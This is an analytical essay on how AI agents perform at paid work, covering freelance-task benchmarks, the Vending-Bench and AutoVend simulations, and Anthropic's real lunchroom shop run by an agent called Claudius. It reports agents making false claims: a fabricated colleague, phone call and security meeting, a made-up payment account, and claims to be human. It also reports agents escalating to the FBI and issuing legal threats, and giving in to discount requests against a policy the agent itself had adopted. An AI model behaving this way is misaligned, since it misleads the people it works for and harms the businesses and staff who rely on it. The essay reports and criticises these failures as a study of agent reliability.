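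The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by the hours a professional had needed and found that the agents' success rates did not fall as the hours increased. The agents still failed at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished some digital art and coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. This is a problem for weighting results by dollar value, because prices in the index rise closely with human hours. A high price therefore shows that a job takes a person a long time, but not that it is hard for an agent.

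### From the value of tasks to income

The Decoder wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "could have earned" $208,050. That would have required Claude to win every job it was able to do, at the original price, and deliver the work at no cost.

SWE-Lancer's own managerial tasks show why winning the jobs can't be assumed. They exist because several people proposed solutions to the same problem and a manager picked one. An agent that can do a job is in the position of one of those bidders. If four equally good bidders compete for each job, an agent able to complete $208,050 worth of work would win about $52,000 of it. A newcomer with no record might win less. The freelancers who supplied the Remote Labor Index had on average completed 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, and their total earnings there averaged $23,364. Claude's full score of over $400,000 is about 17 times that. The two groups of jobs differ,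 but few freelancers are ever offered a million dollars' worth of work to choose from, and [attracting customers proved hard for agents in later trials]

.

Delivering work also costs money, even when an attempt fails and earns nothing. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, producing one submission cost $2.34 on average, so attempting all 240 projects cost about $560. Somebody then had to check the submissions to find the handful of good ones. An evaluator needed 11.4 minutes for each, or nearly 46 hours in all, which comes to $1,140 at the $25 an hour that the invented snack shop paid. Together these costs leave about $20 of Manus's $1,720. Without the checking, Manus would have sent 234 clients work that they had good reason to refuse.

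The same arithmetic applies to stronger agents with larger budgets. If *a* is the chance that the client accepts the work, *P* the price and *c* the cost of an attempt, the expected gain from each job won is *aP* − *c*. With Fable 5's acceptance rate of 15.8 per cent and the average price of $633, *aP* is $100. The agent makes money only if an attempt costs less than $100, and its budget allowed up to $150. At the median price of $200, an attempt would have to cost less than $32. The Center for AI Safety set the budget limit high enough for most projects to finish within it, so actual spending may have been well below $150. But the formula leaves out platform fees, the cost of bidding and the harm a bad review does to later bids.

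An agent could improve these odds by taking only the kinds of job it does well. A business that sold only sound effects and logos might have a much higher acceptance rate than 15.8 per cent. The agent could also hold back inadequate work if it could recognise it, but an experiment by the Center for AI Safety suggests that this is hard. The Center tested whether an AI judge could replace the benchmark's human evaluators. It set a single threshold so that the judge's overall pass rate on four earlier models roughly matched the human rate of 3.3 per cent. On GPT-5.5's work, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent. Even if the judge passed every acceptable project, a freelancer relying on it would have sent out nearly two bad projects for each good one.

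Working for real clients also differs from working on a benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that every brief was complete and told agents not to ask questions. Real clients often leave things out or change their minds, which makes the work harder. But a client who received only eight seconds of an eight-minute video could ask for the rest, and some of the missing parts and broken files might be easy to fix after a complaint. The benchmark doesn't let agents revise their work in this way, so it may understate what they could eventually deliver.

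Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on the Remote Labor Index rise, but they argue that its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Epoch AI, the research group they work for, has since tested agents on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, where the agents must gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two newer models also fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

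Even an agent that met that standard could not count on earning the old prices. Clients paid $200 for a typical project when a person had to spend a day or more on it. If an agent can do the same job for a few dollars, anyone else who rents the same model can too, and competition will push the price down towards the cost. Mazeika and colleagues included a measure of this, "autoflation", which is the fall in the cost of completing the whole set of projects when a buyer uses AI wherever it does acceptable work more cheaply. Higher autoflation saves clients money but reduces the income available to whoever sells the work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was also changing, with clients asking for different combinations of skills and setting larger budgets for AI-related projects. Since the old prices are what clients paid people several years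 ago, an agent entering the market now would have to find out what clients will pay it.

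## Can an agent keep a simulated vending business going?

An agent running a vending machine in a busy place doesn't have to find customers the way a freelancer bids for work, but it does have to learn what people will pay and keep the machine stocked for months. Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in February 2025, tests whether language models can do this in simulation. The best models of the time managed it in most attempts, but every model had attempts that collapsed, often over a delivery that was only hours away. Newer models usually keep trading to the end, but in an October 2026 test, four out of five earned less than a simple set of stock-keeping rules.

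When Backlund and Petersson planned the test in 2024, they also considered online businesses. Backlund explained in *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that a new web shop may never get a visitor, whereas people walk past even a badly run vending machine. He thought any adult could run a vending machine.

### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. To get stock, it searches the web for suppliers and emails them. The replies come from a language model told only to act as a supplier of the product, so it doesn't try to cheat the agent. When the agent places an order, it gets a confirmation with an expected arrival date.

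Delivered goods go into storage. The main agent can't move them into the machine itself, so it sends instructions to a sub-agent, which has tools for restocking, setting prices and collecting cash. Backlund and Petersson separated the two roles because a person would do the sub-agent's work in a real business. The main agent has tools for email, web search, banking and checking stock, along with one that moves the simulation to the next morning.

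If the model replies without using a tool, the software sends it a fixed reminder to continue its mission by using its tools. An attempt ends after 2,000 messages or when the money runs out. Each model gets five attempts with the standard 30,000-token window.

A language model supplies three figures for each product's sales formula: a reference price, the number of units that would sell per day at that price, and a price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −1.5, a price 10 per cent above the reference cuts sales by 15 per cent. The simulation then adjusts the result for other factors, such as the weather, and adds some randomness.

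As an illustration, suppose a drink costs the agent $1, has a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −1.5, and sells 10 units a day at the reference price. Leaving out the adjustments, daily sales at price *p* in a linear model are

10 × (1 − 1.5 × (*p* − 2) / 2) = 25 − 7.5*p*

| Price | Units sold per day | Margin per unit | Daily profit before the $2 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | 18.25 | −$0.10 | −$1.83 |
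| $2.00 | 10 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| $2.17 | 8.73 | $1.17 | $10.21 |

At $0.90 the agent sells over 80 per cent more drinks than at $2.00 but loses money on each one. Profit peaks at about $2.17, only 21 cents a day more than at the reference price. A day with an empty slot costs $10, as much as the better price would add in 48 days. Once an agent has avoided bad prices, it therefore gains far more from staying in stock than from fine-tuning them. GPT-4o mini also priced too low, though less severely. It sold more items than the person who tried the same test, but its prices were too low for the business to grow much.

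The elasticities are a language model's estimates and don't come from sales records. They are realistic enough that an agent can guess a sensible price from its training. Petersson suggested a harder version with absurd demand, in which a chocolate bar might sell best at $20, to test whether agents learn from their own sales. Vending-Bench does include some patterns to discover. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that sales were higher on certain days of the week, a pattern the human player missed.

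### Two models and one person

The first results are from February 2025, and newer models have long since replaced the ones in the table.

| Who ran the machine | Attempts | Average final net worth | Gain on the initial $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,217.93 | $1,717.93 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $906.86 | $406.86 |
| One person | 1 | $844.05 | $344.05 |

The human baseline is one person who played for five hours, so the table can't show that two models were better than people at running a vending machine. That person negotiated with suppliers, stocked a wide range of products to see what sold, and looked up sales statistics. Another person, or the same one on a second try, might have earned much more or less. The player thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however many times they played. Nobody checked this, though it is plausible because the work is simple.

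Claude's results also varied widely. Its worst attempt ended at $476, less than it started with. For five results with that average and minimum, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, must be at least $974. A rough 95 per cent interval for the model's long-run average would therefore span at least about $1,000 to $3,400. The interval is probably wider, because a second attempt also had poor sales.

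Few tests of agents are repeated enough times to detect small differences. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about nine runs per agent to detect a gain of two percentage points at a typical level of variation, and 36 to detect a gain of one point. By the same method, five runs per model can reliably detect only a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. If o3-mini's results were as spread out as Claude's, that would be more than $1,700, but the two averages differed by only $1,311. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), reinforcement-learning researchers had earlier found comparisons from a few runs so unreliable that giving intervals became the recommended practice.

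Andon Labs later ranked models by their worst attempt instead of their average, since a business owner may care most about how badly an agent can fail. At the time of the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, xAI's Grok 4 was first and Claude Opus 4 second, and both had made a profit in all five attempts. That is encouraging but doesn't prove they are reliable, because a model that fails one time in five would still get through five attempts without a failure about a third of the time. The person ranked third but had an unfair advantage, because they made only one attempt and so had fewer chances to do badly.

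In the new ranking, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged $968, less than half of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned, and its worst attempt ended at $444. But it had none of the older model's severe breakdowns, which the averages had hidden, so an owner might reasonably prefer it.

Grok 4 led partly because the test limited the number of actions rather than days. The agents were unaware of this limit, and Grok 4 used fewer actions per day, so its business stayed open longer. Petersson thought its best attempts covered perhaps three times as many days as other models' attempts. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, estimated that it had earned about four times as much as the human player over about five times as many days, which would make its daily profit slightly lower than the human's. Backlund replied that Grok 4 had earned more per day early on and then slowed down. Vending-Bench 2 avoids the problem by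 running for a fixed year.

### From a missing delivery to the FBI

Most of the collapses began when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. The supplier's confirmation gave an expected arrival date, and on that morning the agent told the sub-agent to restock, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day. The sub-agent reported that the items weren't in storage. The agent could have waited for the delivery email or checked again that evening, but it treated the error as a crisis and started working on a problem that didn't exist.

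In its shortest attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed and asked for its remaining money back. When the $2 daily fee continued, the model wrote an "urgent notification of unauthorized charges". About 50 messages later, it emailed the FBI's internet crime centre to report an "automated cyber financial crime". The emails stayed inside the simulation, which had no programmed reply from the FBI.

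When the software reminded Claude to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that only crimes were occurring. Later replies took the form of a crime database entry and a notice that the business was "metaphysically impossible". By its own tally at that point, $24 had been stolen and $476 was left. The $24 is 12 days of fees, and $476 is also the model's worst final score. The agent lost very little money, but it had stopped doing its job for hundreds of messages.

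Part of this failure came from the simulation's design. Petersson explained that Claude was trying to close the business to save its remaining cash, which is a defensible choice for an owner who can't sell anything. A real owner could have given notice to the landlord, but the simulation had no way to close the business.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock before a delivery arrived and concluded that the supplier had taken $272.50 and sent nothing. The goods then reached the storeroom, but the model didn't check again. It emailed the supplier every day, and the deadlines in its legal threats shrank from 30 days to a "1-second notice", in which it demanded $30,926.50. It had correctly added up the price of the goods, 77 days of fees at $2 a day, and $30,500 for the destruction of the business.

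o3-mini also treated goods in transit as delivered, and spent some time trying to reach someone who could help. Then it began writing that it would use the tool to advance to the next day, without calling the tool in the required format. As a result, nothing happened in the simulation. Each reminder drew nearly the same sentence, for about 1,300 messages, until the attempt ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

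In one attempt, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after announcing that the business had failed. It first produced hundreds of useless replies, including an offer to search for cat videos, and then started to write about itself in the third person, as an agent reluctantly checking its inbox. In the process, it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It asked the sub-agent to try restocking again and made some sales. The attempt had stalled because the model wasn't looking at information that had been available for a long time.

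Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that models had failed partly because their balance kept falling and they couldn't stop it. An experiment with GPT-4o mini suggests that the daily fee was not the main problem. Without the fee, sales did not increase, and the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. Raising it to $5 ended every attempt before day 100, when $500 would run out with no income. Starting with $100 instead of $500 also cut sales sharply, because the agent had less time to find a supplier before its money ran out.

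### Did the agents run out of memory?

These breakdowns may have happened because the agent's 30,000-token memory filled up. The model might then handle the long text badly, or lose older information as new messages pushed it out. For each model, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day its memory became full with the average day it stopped selling.

| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Memory full (day) | Difference |
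|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

Growing input alone can't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini stopped selling. The amount of text a model reads stays constant once its memory is full, and Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after that point and o3-mini for 34. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped well before their memories were full, so lost information can't explain their failures.

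Backlund and Petersson also calculated the correlation between the two dates. It was 0.167, where 1 means they rise together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. They took this as evidence that a growing input could not be the only cause. But nine models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so it includes both clearly negative and strongly positive correlations. Leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro alone raises the correlation to 0.81.

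Even a correlation of 0.81 wouldn't show that full memories caused the breakdowns. A model that uses more messages per simulated day fills its memory on an earlier date and also reaches the 2,000-message limit on an earlier date, so the two dates can be correlated for a reason unrelated to memory. The long gaps for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini are better evidence than the correlation.

One experiment tested the effect of memory size directly by having GPT-4o mini run the business with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of memory. It did worse with the larger memories. This is evidence against forgetting as the main problem, since more memory should then have helped, and it suggests that longer input does some harm. But the experiment used only one model, and that model's results varied widely. In the standard set-up, only two of its five attempts ended with a gain.

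The agents also made poor use of the storage outside their memory. Backlund said they kept adding notes to the scratchpad but never really looked anything up. GPT-4o mini used the storage tools about equally often at all three memory sizes, although it needed them most at the smallest. The human player used the scratchpad for suppliers' addresses and account numbers.

In 2026 Backlund gave Latent Space a simpler account. He said the main lesson was more or less that "very filled up context windows crashed the models", and that AI companies weren't yet training models for long contexts when he ran the first tests. The 2025 results don't support putting that much blame on memory.

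Later research suggests that a model's own mistakes are another cause, because they become part of the text it continues. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

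The researchers then replaced the earlier answers in the record with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even in larger models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

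That would fit the vending machine collapses. After 20 furious emails to a supplier, another is the likely next entry, whether or not the memory is full. The fixed reminder may have made things worse by repeating the same line. Petersson accepted this possibility, but argued that a model thrown off by a repeated sentence is a long way from superintelligence. Nobody has tested the explanation on Vending-Bench itself, for example by deleting the angry emails from a failing attempt and letting it continue.

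Sinha and colleagues found that recent models trained to reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. o3-mini, an early model of this kind, still got stuck typing out tool calls, so reasoning didn't prevent every kind of loop. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) separates two abilities that a long task requires, keeping a running count and handling each step. Inserting blocks of text into the record did far more damage to the count than to the handling of steps. Haiku showed a similar split when it did a correct sum about goods it wrongly thought were missing.

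### Newer models against a simple rule

Backlund told Latent Space that models now last the full year "all the time" in Vending-Bench 2. Little more than a year earlier, they frequently collapsed. A fairly small improvement at each step could account for much of this change. Sinha and colleagues derive a formula for a model that gets each step right with probability *p* and never recovers from a mistake. Such a model has an even chance of completing about ln(0.5) / ln(*p*) steps, which is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy, 693 at 99.9 per cent and 6,931 at 99.99 per cent.

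But survival is a low standard for a business. Backlund had said that a fixed program could run a vending machine fairly well by tracking sales and emailing orders automatically. He thought an agent would need long-term coherence only if it was to do better than that, for instance by building relationships with suppliers. Vending-Bench included no such program for comparison, but *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) included one in a larger simulation.

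The agent runs 20 machines in factories, offices, homes, shopping areas and campuses for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. All the machines are stocked from one warehouse. Orders normally take three days to arrive, stock expires, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The demand formula is based on a vending company's records of 220,128 sales over six months, and it matched the total volume of later sales to within 0.7 per cent. The formula's response to prices is still an assumption, as in Vending-Bench.

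The rule-based program sets stock targets from the last 30 days of sales, restocks weekly, keeps the products that sell, and tests small price changes. Each model had three attempts.

| Operator | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | Yuan gained per dollar of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.35 | 34.09 | 1,117 |
| Rule-based program | 210.97 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.43 | 16.70 | 7,023 |
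| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.92 | 27.20 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.04 | 11.33 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.52 | 41.75 | 1,920 |

All 15 attempts by the models ended with more than the starting capital, which no group of models could have managed in early 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its attempts, while the other four models failed to beat it in any of their 12. Three attempts per model is a small sample, but bad luck is unlikely to explain 12 failures out of 12. All the attempts took place in one simulated world, so the models might rank differently in another. The test also left out Anthropic's stronger Fable models.

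Inference was cheap compared with the gains. The figures imply that GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $240 per attempt and DeepSeek about $3. GPT-6.1 Sol gained nearly three times as much as DeepSeek at 80 times the cost, but the extra profit was far larger than the extra cost, so an owner who wanted the most money would still choose it.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted little stock and came closest to the best prices for the goods it sold. But it earned less than half as much as the program, and its machines were completely empty on a quarter of the days. GPT-6.1 Sol's prices were the furthest from the best, but its machines were 89 per cent full on average. As in the drinks example, keeping the machines stocked mattered more than exact prices. The choice of products also mattered, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose best of the five models.

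The models also made milder versions of the earlier stock mistake. On day 170 of one attempt, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites from a warehouse holding 4,701 items. The simulator rejected all 49 instructions because the warehouse didn't have enough of the products Kimi K3 had chosen. Kimi K3 ended the day and waited for the next delivery, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have done in 2025. In another attempt, it ordered 80 more units of a product that hadn't sold for weeks, with 2,158 already in the warehouse. DeepSeek once paid for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan in gross profit since the previous day's visit.

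The newer models were better at recovering from errors than at learning from them. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when only three units were left. After the simulator rejected these requests, the model sent the three units to one site. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them in the same way. In 13 of the 15 attempts, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Changes in season and accumulated stock may explain some of this, but Shi and colleagues found little sign that the agents improved with experience.

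## Why did Anthropic's first AI-run shop lose money?

In March 2025, Andon Labs gave a Claude model a real shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its customers could haggle, unlike the formulas that stand in for customers in Vending-Bench and AutoVend. In five weeks the shop lost between a fifth and a quarter of its starting $1,000. Most of the loss came on a single day, from metal cubes priced below cost. The agent also gave discounts to many people who asked, ignored easy profits and, for part of two days, wrote as if it were human.

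### A fridge with no lock

Petersson told Latent Space that he and Backlund wanted to try a vending business in real life partly because it sounded fun. They expected people to vandalise a machine in a public place, so they asked Anthropic, already a customer of theirs, for space. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. An employee had brought the refrigerator from home, according to *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The refrigerator had no lock. People helped themselves and paid through Venmo, a mobile payment service, and the agent had no way to detect theft.

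The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic nicknamed it Claudius to distinguish it from ordinary uses of Claude. Claudius chose the products, set prices in the checkout system, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could search the web, keep notes and use an email tool. Its instructions allowed it to sell more unusual things than snacks and drinks, but not to order far more than the 30 or so of each product that its storeroom could hold.

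Andon Labs supplied the paid labour and, unknown to Claudius, acted as its wholesaler. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that Petersson and Backlund made deliveries and restocked the shop themselves. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, so its messages to suppliers went to Andon Labs. This protected outside companies from the agent's mistakes, but the trial therefore did not test how Claudius would deal with a real supplier who overcharged or delivered late.

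The customers were Anthropic employees. When the programmer Simon Willison read Anthropic's description of the set-up, he immediately wondered whether they could be trusted not to trick the shop. The employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it.

### The cubes and the missed profits

Anthropic published the shop's net worth as a line on a chart, without a breakdown of sales, fees and stock. Journalists give slightly different final figures. TIME, which had advance access to the research, reported just under $800, while Sherry's *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month* gave about $770. According to Janelle Shane's *When a chatbot runs your store*, published on AI Weirdness, the line fell from $1,000 to about $850, recovered to $900 and then dropped sharply to $750.

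Tungsten cubes caused the sharp drop. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?*, a 2026 New Yorker article, that Claudius's net worth fell by 17 per cent on one day in April. Seventeen per cent of $900 is $153, which matches Shane's reading of the chart. That day accounts for roughly 60 to 75 per cent of the total loss, depending on which final figure is right. Without it, the shop would still have been about $100 below its starting point.

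Tungsten is about as dense as gold, so even a small cube is surprisingly heavy. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius began taking orders for what it called "specialty metal items". TIME reports that it ordered about 40 cubes, more than its storeroom was supposed to hold of any product, and sold most of them at a loss. It had offered prices without first researching what the cubes cost. If this order caused the whole $153 fall, the average shortfall was less than $4 a cube. Customers might well have paid that much more for a desk novelty, and Anthropic thought such items could have had high margins.

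Claudius also missed a large profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that American websites sell for $15. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions. The sale would have made a profit of $85 before delivery and labour, more than a third of the month's loss.

Another customer pointed out that Claudius was charging $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, but Claudius did not change course. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of Sumo Citrus, a large mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. Its failure to adjust prices probably lost less money than its other failings. In the simulations, agents gained little from setting exact prices as long as they avoided very bad ones and kept the machine full, and Claudius did monitor its stock and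 reorder when it ran low.

According to Anthropic, Claudius also told customers for a time to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. Lewis-Kraus instead writes that Claudius itself made payments to the account, and blames these for some of its cash-flow problems. Landymore repeats his version in *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known*. Anthropic's version is more likely to be right, because the company did not give Claudius a payment interface even in the next phase. Nobody has published how much money, if any, customers failed to pay because of the false details.

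The lack of a lock may also have added to the shop's losses. Anything people took without paying for would have reduced its net worth just as a free gift did, and Claudius could not have told the two apart in its accounts. Spoiled food would have had a similar effect. When Lewis-Kraus first visited the shop in May, a few weeks after the period on the chart, its refrigerator contained Japanese cider and a bag of rotting potatoes.

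### Discounts for almost everyone

Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. If they all used the discount, the average customer would pay about 75 per cent of the listed price.

A 25 per cent discount cuts profit by much more than a quarter. The invented snack shop buys each snack for $1.80 and sells it for $3.00, making a gross profit of $1.20. The discount lowers the price to $2.25 and the profit to 45 cents, so the shop would have to sell about 2.7 times as many snacks to earn the same gross profit. A shop that marks up its wholesale costs by less than a third loses money on every discounted sale.

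Employees got more than the standard discount. They talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes and used them to reduce prices it had already quoted. According to Lewis-Kraus, they also made up their own codes, and one person got 100 per cent off. Claudius gave away several items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that customers often succeeded by appealing to fairness, arguing that if a colleague had a code, they should have one too.

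One employee asked whether a staff discount made sense when nearly all the customers were employees. Claudius called this "an excellent point" and wrote about the opportunities and challenges of such a customer base. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

This relapse is more worrying for an owner than the original discount, because Claudius could explain what was wrong with the policy and propose a sensible replacement, but did not follow it when the next customer asked.

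### What Claudius did well

Claudius was good at finding unusual products. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. At another employee's suggestion, it began taking advance orders for special items, a service it called "Custom Concierge". Advance orders are a sound idea for a small shop because it buys only what customers have already requested. But the shop can still sell those items at a loss, as Claudius did with the tungsten cubes, which customers had also requested.

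Claudius refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances. TIME reports that it would not sell methamphetamine. When somebody asked for broadswords and flails, it answered that medieval weapons weren't suitable for a vending machine. So Claudius could keep refusing customers even when many people tried to change its mind, but it refused requests that were merely bad for business much less often than ones that were dangerous or illegal.

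### Sarah, the blazer and the security meeting

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

According to Lewis-Kraus, several customers had complained about orders that never came, and Claudius emailed Andon Labs' management to report the "unprofessional language and tone" of an employee who was supposed to be helping. It claimed to have telephoned the company's main office. Backlund replied that it seemed to have hallucinated the call and that Andon Labs didn't have a main office. That night, Claudius also wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

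The next morning, Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It apologised to one employee who was having trouble finding it, and wrote that it would be at the machine until 10:30. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

Claudius seems to have used the date, 1 April, to explain why it had claimed to be a person. It wrote in its notes that Anthropic's security staff had told it in a meeting that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. There had been no meeting, modification or joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

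Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. It acknowledged that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive and that Claudius had discovered some of them. For example, Claudius had been told in its instructions that it would communicate by email, but it was really using Slack. Anthropic did not name this as the cause.

The instructions may have contributed by describing Claudius like a person, as an owner with a name, an email address and a home office. But they also told it that it was a digital agent, and this did not prevent the episode. Shane argues that a language model is "basically doing improv" and follows its instructions only when that is the most likely way for the text to continue. On this view, a record that already mentioned a colleague, a telephone call and a contract signing could easily continue with a man in a blazer, and the date, 1 April,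 could just as easily provide a way to end the story. Research by Sinha and colleagues, on models that make more mistakes after earlier ones, is consistent with this view.

The explanation is plausible but hard to test, since it could account for almost any story the model might have produced. Andon Labs could have restarted the agent many times from the record of 31 March, with and without Sarah, to see how often it claimed to be human. Nobody has published such a test, and the public evidence is one episode in one shop, which can't show how common the problem was.

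None of the published accounts gives a cost for these two days. Anthropic was more concerned about the effect on people who work with such an agent, and about the risk that many businesses running on similar models could all go wrong for the same reason. Claudius had already given grounds for the first concern by complaining to a worker's managers and citing a telephone call that never took place.

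Some retellings make the episode stranger than it was. Museum of Failure's *Anthropic Project Vend*, for example, wrongly says that Claudius drafted an email to the FBI over a $2 fee. A different Claude model drafted it in the simulated business.

### Missing tools, weak memory or too much politeness?

Anthropic thought many of the mistakes very likely happened because the agent needed better scaffolding, meaning the prompts and tools around the model. It proposed firmer prompts, better search, a way for the agent to review its results, and software for tracking customers. It also wrote that learning and memory were substantial problems, and speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it give in too easily. The errors had different causes, though, and better software would have prevented some more surely than others.

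| Error | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Cubes sold below cost | Showing the purchase cost beside each item |
| Invented Venmo account | Having the checkout system supply the payment details |
| Discounts resumed within days | A limit on discounts in the checkout system |
| $100 offer for Irn-Bru ignored | Better judgment, since Claudius could already look up the price |
| Coke Zero kept at $3.00 | Better judgment, since a customer had already explained the problem |

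The argument that Claudius lost money because it lacked tools is strongest for the tungsten cubes. Claudius could not always see what it had paid for its stock, which Vedomosti blames on the designers rather than the model. That is a little generous to the model, because Claudius could have searched for the price of tungsten or kept a note of what it had paid, and a person in its position would probably have done one or the other. Still, the scaffolding did matter. Anthropic later found that one of its most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered.

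Memory loss is a likely cause of Claudius's return to discounts. Once the discussion of the new policy had dropped out of the context window, the policy could survive only in Claudius's notes, and Anthropic has not said whether Claudius recorded it there. Memory loss would not explain why Claudius agreed to discounts in the first place. Its continued refusal of harmful requests probably came from its training, which does not depend on notes.

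Anthropic returned to the third explanation in December 2025, when it said it suspected that helpfulness training caused many of the problems. It compared the models to a friend who just wants to be nice. This explanation fits the discounts, the gifts and the appeals to fairness very well, but it fits the Irn-Bru offer badly, because taking the $100 would have pleased both the customer and the owner. An agent that simply agreed with people would also have stopped selling Coke Zero. In both cases Claudius replied politely but didn't change how it ran the shop, which looks more like a failure to turn a conversation into a business decision than an excess of kindness.

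Petersson, however, told PYMNTS he thought the biggest reason that agents did worse in the real shop than in simulation was that human customers could talk to them. Claudius's Slack channel let customers request special products, but it also let them bargain with an agent that was poor at it. The comparison with the simulation is loose, since the two tests used different Claude models, customers, products and tools.

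### Was it close to success?

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. Even so, the company wrote that the agent had come close to success and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". It reasoned that most of the failures had clear remedies and that models were improving quickly. It added that an AI manager would not have to be perfect for companies to adopt it, as long as it matched human performance at a lower cost in some cases.

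Many journalists thought this absurd. Al-Sibai, in *Anthropic Let an AI Agent Run a Small Shop*, rejected the claim that Claudius had been close to success and thought the trial showed how bad AI was at managing things in the real world. Landymore called the shop a disaster and the task no harder than running a lemonade stand. Cooper, in *The Morning After*, joked that Anthropic naturally considered the experiment a great success, though the company had not written that. PC Gamer's *Anthropic tasked an AI with running a vending machine in its offices* also judged that AI was not ready for the job, but added "Not yet, at least".

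The critics are right about that month's results. A shop with free floor space and a captive group of customers lost money, and a simple rule against selling below cost would have prevented much of the loss. The figures are a weaker guide to how far Claudius was from breaking even, because one bad order caused most of the loss. Without that order, the shop would still have lost $100, and its accounts don't show whether that money went on discounts, labour, theft or spoiled food.

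Maras (2025), in *Will AI replace traditional vending?*, criticised the test from the vending trade's perspective. Commercial operators make money by servicing many machines along a route, so a test with one refrigerator restocked by a partner company can't show whether an agent could plan routes, run a warehouse, maintain equipment or limit waste and theft. He also suggested that much of the hostility in the press was a reaction to an earlier warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Maras expected AI to change vending gradually, through pricing and sales analysis tools that operators were starting to use.

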